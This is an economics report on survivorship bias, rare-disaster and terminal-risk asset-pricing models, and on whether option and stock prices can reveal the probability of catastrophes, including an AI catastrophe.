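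Survivorship bias distorts estimates of the risk of a bad outcome more than estimates of the average return. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run*, studied 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, including periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure. They added each country only once it would have counted as developed at the time, to avoid choosing countries for their later success. They then joined random stretches of these histories into many simulated 30-year periods.

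| Result of investing 1 dollar in one country's stocks for 30 years | All 39 countries | United States only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing money after inflation | 12.1% | 1.2% |
| Chance of doing as badly as Japan after 1989 (a 21% loss) | Not given | 0.5% |
| Real value in the worst 5 percent of cases | $0.47 or less | Not given |
| Real value in the worst 1 percent of cases | $0.14 or less | Not given |

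American data alone therefore make a long-run loss look about ten times rarer than it was across developed countries. This is consistent with the small effect on the world index, because an investor with all their money in one country bore the full loss if that country's market collapsed, while someone who owned shares everywhere lost only a small part of their wealth.

### What carries over to AI

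Russia's losses are on record because the Paris and London exchanges stayed open. Hong Kong newspapers printed prices for Shanghai companies after the Shanghai exchange closed. Foreign scholars later recovered prices from archives, and foreign governments negotiated settlements. An AI catastrophe confined to one country could leave the same kind of record, and claims on its companies might keep some value abroad as long as anyone thought a later government might honour them.

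If every market collapsed at once, there would be no stock exchange abroad to price the losses and no outside government to press for payment. Spreading investments across countries would not help either. The low failure rate of national markets, estimated at 0.4 percent a year, does not put a limit on this risk, because it comes from countries that mostly failed or survived separately, and a worldwide AI catastrophe could end all of them together. The absence of such an event from the world index does not show that the risk is low, because nobody would be compiling the index after one.

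Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended this reasoning to human extinction in *Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that people can't see in their own past any catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. If a disaster has a 50 percent chance of striking each of 100 planets, and prevents intelligent life nine times out of ten, we would expect observers on the 50 planets that escape it and on five of the 50 that don't. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, would have the disaster in their past, so their inhabitants would badly underestimate the 50 percent risk. The effect is stronger for more lethal disasters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) were more reassuring in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*. They inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below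 1 in 14,000, and argued that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this estimate much. They reasoned that if the danger had been high, most observers would have lived early in their species' history and looked back on a much shorter past. That argument is weaker if observers could only have appeared late, and the bound does not cover dangers that people create themselves, such as AI.

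## Why does the end of the world move prices differently from a depression?

Investors can fear human extinction in advance, and that fear affects what they will pay for assets. In the basic disaster model it pushes interest rates up, whereas fear of a depression pushes them down. Barro worked out the difference in the 2005 draft of his model. It includes both survivable disasters and terminal events, such as an all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision, which strike independently with yearly probabilities p and h. (The draft's letter for h is q, which the 2006 article uses for f.)

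### One claim, two dangers

If we ignore impatience and growth, a claim that pays 1 next year to anyone alive to collect it sells for 1 today when there is no danger.

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would destroy a share b of consumption. Under the pricing rule, ordinary years add 1 − p to the price, and the disaster adds p × (1−b)^−γ, its probability times the value of a unit of consumption then. The price rises to 1 + p[(1−b)^−γ − 1]. Because the buyer pays more for the same payment, the return falls by about p[(1−b)^−γ − 1].

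Now suppose the danger is a terminal event with probability h. The price falls to 1 − h, because the asset pays 1 if the world survives and nobody collects if it ends. If the world survives, the buyer earns a return of about h on the 1 − h paid.

A stock loses the share b of its payoff in a survivable disaster. It protects its owner less than the safe claim does, so its expected return falls less, and the gap between the two returns widens by b times the fall in the risk-free rate. In a terminal event, stocks and safe claims are equally useless. Both returns rise by h, and the gap between them stays the same. With impatience, growth and ordinary fluctuations put back, and with bills that always pay in a survivable disaster, the model gives

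risk-free rate = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + h − p[(1−b)^−γ − 1]

equity premium = γσ² + p × b × [(1−b)^−γ − 1]

The terminal probability h appears in the first formula but not the second. If a disaster halves consumption and γ is 3, the bracket equals 7. The table shows the effect of different dangers in percentage points a year.

| Yearly danger | Risk-free rate | Expected return on stocks | Equity premium |
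|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% survivable | −1.4 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.2% terminal | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2% survivable and 0.2% terminal | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| 0.2% survivable and 1.4% terminal | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

In the last row, the terminal risk cancels the effect of the survivable disaster on the interest rate. Someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that investors feared neither disaster. The premium would still reflect the survivable risk, but not the terminal one.

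People save for a depression because they expect to need the money badly. They have no such reason to save for the end of the world, and the chance of never spending their savings is a reason to consume more now. A higher h therefore has exactly the same effect as greater impatience, ρ. Barro notes that the economist Joel Slemrod had already made this argument about saving and the fear of nuclear war.

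The extra return from h exists only in a world that has survived, and it is entirely luck. In the example above, the claim costs 1 − h and pays 1 with probability 1 − h, so its return averaged over all outcomes is zero, just as it would be without the danger. If the disaster instead halves consumption and γ is 3, luck accounts for only 13 percent of the disaster premium in a sample where no disaster occurs.

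Terminal risk also lowers share prices. In Barro's draft, a terminal probability of 1 percent a year lowers the price-earnings ratio from 24.7 to 19.6. The effect of a survivable danger on share prices depends on ψ, people's willingness to move consumption between years. Terminal risk acts like added impatience, which lowers share prices at any value of ψ, so its effect should depend much less on that disputed number.

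The rise in interest rates also depends on the assumption that the number of trees is fixed. When people want to save less, returns have to rise until someone is willing to own the existing trees. The 2006 article includes a version in which people can plant trees, and a new tree always costs one unit of fruit. Its return then depends on how much fruit it yields and how often disasters destroy trees, and impatient people plant less. Barro did not include terminal events in this version. If they work like impatience there too, a 0.2 percent terminal risk would leave returns unchanged and slow economic growth by 0.2 ÷ γ, or about 0.07 points a year. Real firms can cut investment, but not instantly, so fear of the end of the world might partly raise interest rates and partly reduce saving.

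### Losing every claim

A revolution that cancels all shares and debts affects their prices in the same way as the end of the world, even though most people survive it. The claims pay nothing, so their payoff multiplied by marginal utility is zero, however badly their owners need money. Their prices fall in proportion to the probability of the revolution, and their returns are higher for as long as it doesn't happen.

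In Barro's model, assets are trees and people consume their fruit. He imagines a "tree reform" that gives all the trees to new owners at random. The economy consumes as much as before, but the old claims are worthless. The effect of such a default on prices is proportional to the size of the loss, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything has the same effect as a 2 percent chance of losing half. In a survivable disaster, by contrast, halving the loss reduces the effect on prices by much more than half.

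Expropriation and extinction do differ in how they affect demand for other assets. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and a person's own skills do better in crises where stocks and bills both fail. If a revolution also made people poor, these assets would be very valuable afterwards, so fear of a revolution should raise their prices today. Fear of extinction gives people no such reason to buy them, because nobody would be left to benefit.

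Expropriation leaves survivors to record it, so a history that contained a representative number of general defaults would show no extra return from h. Expropriation is equivalent to the end of the world only if every claim fails together. If a government seized shares but honoured its bills, the equity premium would have to include compensation for that risk.

### Wars that raise both dangers

Barro used the risks of depression and of the end of the world to explain why American interest rates and share prices were both low during some wars. Price-earnings ratios fell early in both world wars and were very low in the first year of the Korean War. In his 2005 model, a higher probability of depression (p) alone lowers interest rates but raises price-earnings ratios, while a higher probability of the end of the world (h) does the reverse.

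The model can produce low interest rates and low share prices together if h rises by three to seven times as much as p, assuming that disasters halve output, γ = 3 and p starts at 1 percent. Barro's example is in the third column.

| | Before the war | p rises to 1.5% | p rises to 1.5% and h to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 2.6% | −0.7% | 1.8% |
| Expected return on stocks | 6.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
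| Equity premium | 3.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Price-earnings ratio | 24.7 | 39.2 | 19.4 |

Barro interprets the 2.5 percent as a chance of general default, since few people would have expected the world to end. On this view, share prices recovered later in the wars because Allied victories reduced both dangers. He attributes the high price-earnings ratios between 1930 and 1934 to a rise in p without a rise in h. A collapse in company earnings would also raise the ratio, whatever investors feared.

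The example gets the directions right, but its interest rate falls by only 0.8 points, while Barro estimates that the actual rate fell by about 8 points between 1914 and 1918. By the same formulas, an 8-point fall combined with lower share prices would require p to rise by more than 2 percentage points and h by more than 6. It is hard to believe that American investors in 1918 saw an extra 6 percent chance each year of losing everything they owned. The explanation also uses two unmeasured probabilities to fit two facts, and Barro says it needs estimates of how those probabilities changed over time.

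### Nuclear war and default on bills

Mehra and Prescott objected that real interest rates did not fall when people feared nuclear war. Barro replied in the draft that they had confused the two kinds of disaster. A nuclear war might leave a ruined country or no country at all, so fear of it pushes interest rates both up and down.

Barro's 2006 article makes the same point without a terminal event. In its model, a greater danger of nuclear war raises both p and the probability f that bills partly default in a disaster. These push interest rates in opposite directions, so Barro concludes that the model's prediction for the Cuban missile crisis is ambiguous.

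Raising the terminal risk h does not change the equity premium, but raising f, the share of disasters in which bills do as badly as stocks, reduces it. A 0.2 percent chance that consumption will halve adds 0.7 percentage points to the premium if bills always pay in full, 0.35 points if they do as badly as stocks in half of all disasters, and nothing if they always do as badly.

Whether fear of a disaster raises or lowers a bill's promised yield depends on how much the bill would pay in that disaster. At γ = 3, a unit of consumption is worth eight times as much after consumption halves. A bill that then pays only a quarter of what it promised is still worth twice as much to its owner as a fully paid bill in normal times, so fear of the disaster lowers its promised yield. The promised yield rises only if the bill pays less than an eighth of what it promised. If the bill pays nothing, its price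 is the same as if the disaster were the end of the world.

Barro's defence makes the theory harder to test, because it allows the same danger to raise or lower interest rates. Barro considered measuring the danger with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks catastrophe is closer. He decided against it because he thought the people who set the clock always treated toughness as dangerous and disarmament as safe.

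### Almost everything lost

The effect of a disaster on interest rates must change direction somewhere between a loss of half of all consumption and a loss of all of it, but the formula does not show this. The figures below assume a 0.2 percent yearly chance of disaster, γ = 3 and bills that pay in full as long as anyone is left.

| Share of consumption lost | Worth of one unit afterwards | Effect on the risk-free rate, in points | Effect on the premium, in points |
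|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| 75% | 64 | −12.6 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | −200 | +180 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | −200,000 | +198,000 |
| 100% (terminal) | Nobody left | +0.2 | 0 |

A fall of 200 points is possible because the formula treats time as continuous. In one-year steps, the safe claim costs 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 1,000, or about 3. People would give up about three units of consumption now for one unit next year because of an event with a 1 in 500 chance.

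Real interest rates have never looked like this. Either investors think the chance of such losses is much lower than 0.2 percent a year, or they do not expect bills to be repaid after one, or extreme poverty does not raise marginal utility as steeply as the formula assumes.

*On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) gives the condition for prices to remain finite under a power law fitted to past disasters. The size of a disaster is z, normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster, so z is 2 when consumption halves and 10 when it falls by 90 percent. The chance of a disaster larger than z shrinks in proportion to z^−α, while a unit of consumption in the disaster is worth z^γ times as much as in normal times. The equity premium is finite only if α is greater than γ. Otherwise it is infinite, and the risk-free rate is minus infinity.

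Barro and Jin's best estimate of α for consumption is 4.2. A single power law fitted to all 99 disasters gave 6.3, but it badly underestimated the number of large disasters, so they fitted a separate law to losses above 27.5 percent. Only 22 disasters were that large, and the 95 percent range for α runs from 2.7 to 6.1, so the disaster record alone cannot rule out an infinite premium at γ = 3. They rule it out because the actual premium is finite, and they accept only values of γ that give a premium of about 5 percent before leverage.

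They also point out that the record could easily contain no example of a much rarer and more extreme kind of disaster. If such a disaster had a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year in each country, independently, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing none in 5,000 annual observations. At γ = 3, a 0.01 percent annual chance of losing 90 percent of consumption would still lower the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points and add 9 to the premium, if bills paid in full. That is more than the entire historical premium, so the puzzle would then be why the premium is so low.

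### Fat tails without disasters

In *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, Weitzman (2005) reached a similar result without assuming any disasters. Consumption growth in his model follows a normal distribution, but investors have to estimate its average and variance from the past. Economists usually treat the historical variance as the true one.

An investor who is unsure of the variance has to average over all its possible values, including high ones. This produces a t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution and so makes extreme outcomes more likely. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a fall in consumption shrinks so quickly with its size that very large falls hardly affect prices, even though each would raise marginal utility enormously. Under a t distribution, marginal utility rises faster than the probability shrinks, so its average is infinite.

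Weitzman uses one number to set how much of this uncertainty investors start with. As that number moves the model from a normal towards a t distribution, the equity premium rises without limit and the risk-free rate falls without limit. At one value in between, the model matches the premium, the risk-free rate and the volatility of stock returns almost exactly. That is an impressive fit for a single number, but nobody has measured the beliefs it describes.

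The model also has a "risk-free" asset that pays one unit of consumption in every possible future, including those in which almost nothing is left to consume. This assumption causes the extreme results in Barro and Jin's model too.

### Why claims fail before the limit

Crooked Timber's *Marty Weitzman on the equity premium* (2004), a blog post about an earlier version of this idea, recalls that previous explanations based on catastrophe failed because it was hard to describe an event that ruined stocks but left bonds safe. Hyperinflation, revolution and nuclear war did not qualify. Depressions do, as Barro's data show, but the more extreme a disaster is, the less likely anyone is to repay a bond.

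If a government's debt equals one year's output and a disaster destroys 90 percent of output, the debt then equals ten years' output. Even if the government wanted to repay it, it would have to take nearly everything from people who were already desperate.

Barro and Jin ask of a risk-free payment after the end of the world, "from whom and to whom?" They replace the safe bill with one that loses a share Φ(b) of its value in a disaster of size b. The premium becomes

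equity premium = γσ² + p × average of {[b − Φ(b)] × [(1−b)^−γ − 1]}

The first bracket is how much more a stock loses than a bill. The second is the increase in marginal utility, which grows without limit as b approaches 1. If bills also lose everything at that limit, the first bracket shrinks to zero. If it shrinks fast enough, the premium remains finite, and a total loss may add nothing to the premium.

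Bills did lose value in the worst kinds of crisis. Barro and Jin have bill returns for 58 of their 99 falls in consumption. The median real return was 1.4 percent a year in the 33 peacetime crises and −6.2 percent in the 25 wartime ones. This supports the idea that Φ(b) rises, but it is weak evidence about losses near 90 percent, which no country in these data suffered.

Yields in this range therefore depend heavily on beliefs about repayment. If a bill has only a 1 percent chance of paying after the 90 percent loss, the same 0.2 percent chance of disaster lowers its promised yield by 1.8 percentage points instead of 200. If the chance of payment is less than 1 in 1,000, the fear of disaster raises the yield, as it does with a terminal event. Barro and Jin also acknowledge that it may be unreasonable to assume the same γ at extremely low consumption. Disaster models are thus least reliable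 for catastrophes that are worse than a depression but that some people survive.

### Deaths that leave survivors no poorer

Some catastrophes kill many people without making the survivors much poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2020) give the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 as their main example in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They say it killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on output or survivors' consumption.

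Martin and Pindyck measure the harm of a catastrophe by how much consumption society would give up to avoid it. To value a death, they use studies of how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, for example in dangerous jobs. These studies put the value of a life at between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. At γ = 2, one death is as bad as an 88 percent fall in that person's consumption, and an event that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everybody's consumption.

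A 2 percent yearly chance that everyone's consumption would actually fall by 26 percent would lower the risk-free rate by about 1.6 points. But survivors of the pandemic are no poorer, so an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to them as before, and they have no reason to pay more for safe assets. The only direct effect on prices comes from each investor's own chance of dying, which is 2 percent × 5 percent, or 0.1 percent a year. For an investor with no interest in leaving money to others, this works like a terminal risk and raises the required return by 0.1 points, while an investor whose heirs would value the money just as much would require no extra return.

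A pandemic could also change how much survivors consume. Martin and Pindyck mention that a shortage of workers could lower their consumption, while other researchers assume that survivors inherit the wealth of the dead and consume more. If survivors consume more, an extra unit of consumption would be worth less to them after the pandemic, so fear of a pandemic would raise interest rates.

Martin and Pindyck estimate that society would give up about 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate pandemics that have a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and kill 4 percent of the population on average. About 40 percent of that amount is due to the separate risk of economic disasters, which makes any further loss more painful. The estimate depends heavily on the value of a life. If a life is worth 7 times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion,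 nearly four times the present value of American output over the next 40 years. With a multiple of 2 or 3, society would still give up 4 to 9 percent of consumption, depending on γ and the probability of pandemics. People could therefore be willing to pay this much to remove a danger that has almost no effect on stock and bond prices.

These valuations apply only to small risks of death. As the risk grows, people become willing to pay more for each small reduction in it, because they are less likely to be able to use the money they keep. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser call this the "dead anyway" effect. People save less when they fear the end of the world for the same reason.

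## Can the probability of a catastrophe be read from market prices?

Disaster models calculate the asset prices that a given disaster risk would produce. It is much harder to work backwards from prices to the probability investors assign to a catastrophe, because prices also depend on its severity and investors' risk aversion, and many combinations of the three give the same price.

### One premium, many disasters

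If Treasury bills always pay in full, the risk of a disaster adds p × b × [(1−b)^−γ − 1] to the equity premium, where p is the disaster's annual probability, b is the fraction of consumption it destroys, and γ is investors' relative risk aversion. With γ = 4, three disasters with very different probabilities and sizes add about the same amount.

| Yearly probability | Share of consumption lost | Points added to the premium | Effect on the risk-free rate, in points |
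|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 25% | 7.6 | −30 |
| 1% | 50% | 7.5 | −15 |
| 0.2% | 64% | 7.5 | −12 |

Even if we knew that disasters added exactly 7.5 points to the premium, we could not tell whether investors expected one every seven years or one every 500 years. The exact value of γ is also unknown. If it is 3, a 1 percent chance of a halving adds only 3.5 points, and the chance would have to be 2.1 percent to add 7.5.

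As the last column shows, dividing the increase in the premium by the fall in the risk-free rate gives b, the size of the loss. But nobody observes the fall in the rate, only the rate itself, which also depends on impatience, expected growth and the risk of a terminal event.

### An estimate from stock returns

In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) tried to infer the risk of a catastrophe from American data for 1947–2008. In their model, shocks of random size destroy part of the economy's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. A share is a claim on that capital, so its price falls by the same percentage as the capital does.

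They began with the variability of monthly stock returns, how lopsided the returns were and how often extreme values occurred. These three measurements determine the size of ordinary fluctuations, the frequency of shocks (λ) and how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger (α). The equity premium then gave a γ of 3.1, and the risk-free rate gave the rate of impatience. The expected number of shocks a year that destroy at least a share L of capital is

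λ × (1 − L)^α

with λ = 0.734 and α = 23.17. A shock therefore arrives about every 1.4 years, but the average one destroys only 4 percent of capital.

| Share of capital destroyed | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 6.2% | 96% |
| 15% or more | 1.7% | 57% |
| 25% or more | 0.09% | 4.6% |
| 35% or more | 0.003% | 0.2% |

The 1.7 percent matches Barro's rate for falls in output of 15 percent or more, but Pindyck and Wang's disasters are milder. The formula gives an average loss of about 18 percent, compared with Barro's 29 percent. Even so, they calculate that society would accept a permanent consumption tax of about 7 percent to prevent any shock from destroying more than 15 percent of capital.

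The figures for large shocks are extrapolated from small ones because, according to Pindyck and Wang, the period contained no sudden loss of 10 percent of capital. The model also cannot distinguish a stock market crash from physical destruction. In October 1987, for example, the S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value in one day, but the crash destroyed no factories.

A more basic problem is that Pindyck and Wang estimate the shocks without the equity premium and use it only afterwards, to find risk aversion, γ. If investors demanded a large premium for a catastrophe that had left no trace in monthly returns, the method would raise its estimate of risk aversion, not of the probability of catastrophe. By the model's formula, ordinary fluctuations account for 5.6 points of the 6.6-point premium, and shocks of 15 percent or more account for about 0.3. The share from ordinary fluctuations is this large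 because the model makes consumption as volatile as the stock market, although American consumption has been far steadier since the war.

### Do speculators foresee no catastrophe?

In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, the economist Robin Hanson used these results and the formula to estimate the chance of much larger losses over two centuries, and found it was close to zero. He then repeated the calculation with Barro and Jin's estimate of α from past disasters, which makes large losses more likely.

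The first two rows of the table follow Hanson's calculations, and the other two correct an inconsistency in the second row. Barro and Jin counted only disasters of 10 percent or more, but Hanson combined their α with Pindyck and Wang's much higher frequency of shocks. This combination implies a loss of at least 10 percent about every two and a half years, ten times as often as in the historical record. The corrected rows use a disaster rate of 3.6 percent a year.

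| Chance over 200 years of losing at least | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pindyck and Wang's estimates | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | Practically zero |
| Hanson's version with Barro and Jin's α | 85% | 0.6% | 1 in a million |
| The same α with the historical frequency | 17% | 0.06% | 1 in 10 million |
| Barro and Jin's separate α for large disasters | 29% | 0.7% | 1 in 50,000 |

The estimated probability of a 50 percent loss ranges from 1 in 60,000 to more than 1 in 4, depending on how one extends the curve beyond the data. Only the first row comes entirely from market data.

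Hanson accepts that markets would not price extinction, because it would destroy all assets and investors. But he doubts that extinction could be likely if there is almost no chance of losing even 95 percent of capital. This argument is reasonable for dangers such as wars, which come in every size and whose worst case is an extreme version of a common event. It is much weaker for a danger that has no mild form, or one that kills people and leaves capital intact. Hanson adds that a single power law would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern from small ones.

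Pindyck and Wang's method could not detect a terminal risk even if investors were sure it existed. If such a risk acts like impatience in their model, as it does in Barro's 2005 draft, investors who feared a 1 percent yearly chance of the end of the world would look 1 percentage point more impatient. Pindyck and Wang estimate impatience at 5 percent a year, but their data don't show how much of that comes from fear of a terminal event.

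Hanson also challenges anyone who disagrees with speculators to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. For survivable disasters, someone could disagree and still decline because this insurance is expensive. In Pindyck and Wang's model, insurance against losses of 40 percent or more costs 5.6 times its expected payout. Someone who thought such losses three times as likely as other investors did would still expect to lose money on it.

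### Puts and risk-neutral probability

Options give more direct evidence because their payoffs depend on how far prices fall in the future. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a one-year put on it has an exercise price of 60. The put pays 10 if the index ends the year at 50 and nothing if it ends above 60, so its buyer is in effect insuring against a disaster.

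In the two-state example from the start of this report, consumption and the risky claim both halve with a probability of 2 percent, and γ is 3. The put pays 10 in that case, when a unit of consumption is worth eight times as much as usual, so its price is 0.02 × 8 × 10, or 1.6, while its average payout is 0.2.

An analyst who ignored risk aversion would conclude from that price that a crash was much more likely than 2 percent. The probability implied by prices if investors are treated as indifferent to risk is the risk-neutral probability:

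risk-neutral probability = real probability × worth of a unit in the disaster ÷ price of the safe claim

Here it is 0.02 × 8 ÷ 1.14, or 14 percent. This figure combines what people in the example believe with how badly they would need the money, so none of them believes it.

Meyerheim (2025), in *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, finds a gap of similar size in a model fitted to long-run returns. *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8*, a summary of the paper on 190 Research Blog, gives a real probability of about 1.7 percent a year and a risk-neutral probability of about 13 percent. Meyerheim assumes that a disaster cuts consumption by 29 percent and that investors have "tail aversion", a dislike of bad outcomes beyond ordinary risk aversion.

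The model takes the 1.7 percent from history, not from prices. An analyst can recover it from the 13 percent only by knowing to divide by about eight. Barro's baseline gives about the same divisor without tail aversion, because it includes a few very large losses. With a single loss of 29 percent and no tail aversion, γ would have to be about 6 for the same divisor. According to 190 Research Blog, telling Meyerheim's investors from ordinary risk-averse ones could take 40 years of annual data.

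### Disaster probabilities from option prices

Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, estimated the real probability of a disaster from puts with exercise prices 10 to 50 percent below the market price. They first checked that these puts insure against sudden disasters. The typical size of everyday price movements grows with the square root of time, so a put with an exercise price at the current market price should cost about twice as much for four months as for one. A sudden disaster is four times as likely in four months as in one, so a put with an exercise price far below the market price should cost four times as much. Prices in seven stock markets fit both predictions closely.

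The ratio of risk-neutral to real probability depends on the put's exercise price. With plausible values for γ and the sizes of disasters, Barro and Liao calculate a ratio of 5 for an exercise price 10 percent below the market and 40 for one 50 percent below. The high price of the second put compensates its seller for the risk of ruin in years when everyone else is poor.

Their estimate of the yearly probability of disaster in the United States averaged 6.2 percent between 1994 and 2018. It rose to 42 percent in late 2008 and was about 1 percent in early 2017. The average is well above the historical rate of 3 to 4 percent. At the estimated rates, the country had a 22 percent chance of avoiding a disaster over the whole period.

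These levels rest on an assumed γ of 3. Comparing puts with different exercise prices identifies only the difference between α and γ, so a γ of 4 would fit just as well if α were also higher by one. Under Barro and Liao's formula, those values would lower the estimated chance of a disaster by about a fifth and the estimated chance of losing half of consumption by more than half. The pattern over time does not depend on the level of γ, but it does assume that γ stays constant. If investors became more risk averse in 2008, that would explain part of the apparent rise in danger.

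The longer record raises another doubt, because the estimated probability averaged 0.4 percent a year from June 1983 to September 1987 and 7.0 percent in 1994–2018. The one-day stock market crash of October 1987 probably did not increase the danger to the American economy seventeenfold. Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*, mention that traders before 1987 may have priced options mechanically, with a standard formula that leaves out crashes. If so, option prices in those years contained very little information about disasters.

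### Smaller disasters, or changing fears?

Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options*, also used options but concluded that investors feared much smaller disasters than Barro's. They assumed that the odds of disaster never change and that consumption moves closely with stock returns, which let them convert option prices into a distribution of consumption growth and compare it with one based on past disasters.

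| | Based on past disasters | Based on option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in consumption per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Average jump | About −26% | −0.6% |
| γ needed | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Chance of a year at least 3 standard deviations below average | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Chance of a year at least 5 standard deviations below average | 0.79% | 0.02% |

The two versions give the same probability of a year in which consumption growth is about 10 percentage points below average. Their probabilities of a year about 17 points below average differ by a factor of about 40, and the premium in Barro's model comes from these larger losses.

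Seo and Wachter reply that the mistake is assuming that the odds of disaster are constant. Traders quote option prices as implied volatility, the volatility that would justify the price if returns followed a normal distribution. From 1996 to 2012, it averaged 21 percent for three-month puts with a strike price at the market price and 24 percent for those with a somewhat lower strike. A model with large disasters and constant odds gives 11 and 20 percent. It makes the puts with the higher strike far too cheap because stocks in that model barely move between disasters. Backus and his co-authors solved this problem by replacing rare disasters with frequent small jumps.

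Seo and Wachter instead let the probability of disaster vary, so that share prices move every month as it rises and falls. Implied volatility for options struck at the market price then rises to 20 percent, with the large disasters still in place and γ at 3. They took the model's parameters from earlier work that had not used option prices, which makes the fit more convincing. They also point out that frequent jumps would have shown up in consumption. If the option-based distribution were right, the chance of seventy years as steady as the United States has had since the war would be less than one in a million.

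Seo and Wachter's result is a strong reply to the claim that options rule out large disasters, but it does not make options a good measure of how large disasters are. They tried two very different sets of disasters, one with many mild losses and a few of 50 to 70 percent, and another centred on 30 percent with few extreme losses. Both gave nearly the same option prices. They present this as evidence that their result is robust, but it also means that an analyst cannot tell from these prices which of the two sets investors fear.

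### Dark matter

Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan apply the term "dark matter" to economic models that depend heavily on features nobody can measure well, such as the size and probability of disasters. The term comes from astronomy, where dark matter is inferred from its gravitational pull on the stars without being seen directly. A small change in one of a model's hard-to-measure features can greatly change its predictions, and the data are too sparse to show that the change is wrong.

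A related objection is that the reasoning is circular, because economists infer the probability of disaster, p, from asset prices and then use it to explain asset prices. If they choose p so that the model produces the observed premium, the match is no evidence that disasters cause the premium. Seo and Wachter partly avoid this problem by taking disasters from consumption records and testing the model on options. Inferring p from prices is legitimate if the aim is only to measure fear and the model is right. But a wrong model also produces a value for p, and the calculation doesn't show that it is wrong.

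Huang, Jin and Zhou estimate a changing probability of disaster without using market prices in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* (*Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*). They use the consumption records of 42 countries, some going back to 1833. In their model, a world disaster can raise the probability of a disaster in each country, and a disaster this year makes another more likely next year. Sudden events can also raise the probability before any disaster begins.

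The method puts the probability of a world disaster above 50 percent in 1914–1916, 1931 and 1940–1944. It identifies no world disaster in 2007–2009, when Barro and Liao's estimate from options peaked. The two results are compatible because investors can fear a disaster that never arrives. With probabilities estimated this way, matching average returns requires a γ of 5.2. This is lower than the 6.4 in the model with slow disasters and recoveries, but higher than the value of about 3 that most studies support. The estimated probability also helps predict stock returns over long periods, including returns that Huang and colleagues did not use to estimate the model.

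This avoids the circularity but gives up the main advantage of prices, which is that they can reflect a danger with no precedent. A probability estimated from past consumption can rise only in response to patterns already seen in the consumption data. Surveys are another independent source. Huang and colleagues cite one from 2016 in which 45 percent of American respondents called concern about economic disasters a very or extremely important influence on how much they invested in stocks. This is direct evidence that people think about disasters, but it does not show how likely they believe one is.

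### What an analyst could infer about AI

Suppose option prices implied a 2 percent risk-neutral chance that American share prices would halve within a year. That figure covers every cause, including wars and depressions, so the part due to AI could be at most 2 percent. If share prices halved only when consumption did too, and γ is 3, the real probability from all causes would be roughly 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25 percent. This would be useful evidence against the view that investors expect an AI-caused depression in the coming year.

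However, the divisor depends on how AI would affect consumption. If AI halved share prices but left most investors' consumption unchanged, an extra unit of consumption would be worth no more than usual, and the real probability could be the full 2 percent. An analyst would therefore need a fairly detailed picture of the catastrophe before using option prices to estimate its probability.

The options that Barro and Liao studied expire within six months. If investors expected AI to become dangerous in three years, they would have no reason to insure against it with a six-month put, unless they thought others would get scared and sell before it expired. Longer options would cover more of the risk, but ordinary price movements can also cause large falls over several years, so those options insure less specifically against a disaster.

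Changes in option prices are easier to interpret than their level, because an error in the assumed γ affects every date similarly. If puts with strike prices far below the market became much more expensive just after news about AI, and nothing else had happened, investors would probably have become more worried about a severe fall. The prices alone would not show whether investors thought a fall was more likely, expected a deeper one, or had become less willing to bear risk.

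The 2 percent limit applies only to events after which the put would pay. If put sellers had only an even chance of surviving the disaster, the same price would be consistent with twice the probability. If AI killed everyone or destroyed all financial claims, no put would pay. A 1 percent chance of that would lower the put's price by about 1 percent, which is too little to notice.

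## Which AI catastrophes could markets price, and which could they not?

The effect of an AI catastrophe on prices depends on what investors expect it to leave standing. For their fear to leave a mark that an analyst could recognise, four conditions have to hold:

1. Investors give the catastrophe some weight.
2. Some of them expect to be alive and poorer afterwards.
3. Some traded asset would pay off differently from the rest.
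4. Courts, exchanges, clearing houses and money would still work well enough to pay.

These conditions follow from the pricing rule, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by the value of a unit of consumption in that outcome and by the asset's payoff. If investors ignore the danger, they act as if its probability were zero. If none of them expects to be poorer, they have no reason to value money more in that event than in any other. If every asset would lose the same share of its value, all prices shift together and the premium stays the same. The last condition concerns whether a promised payoff would arrive. An option's clearing house, for example, pays the buyer if the seller cannot. If the clearing house failed in the crash, a put might be worthless just when its owner needed it.

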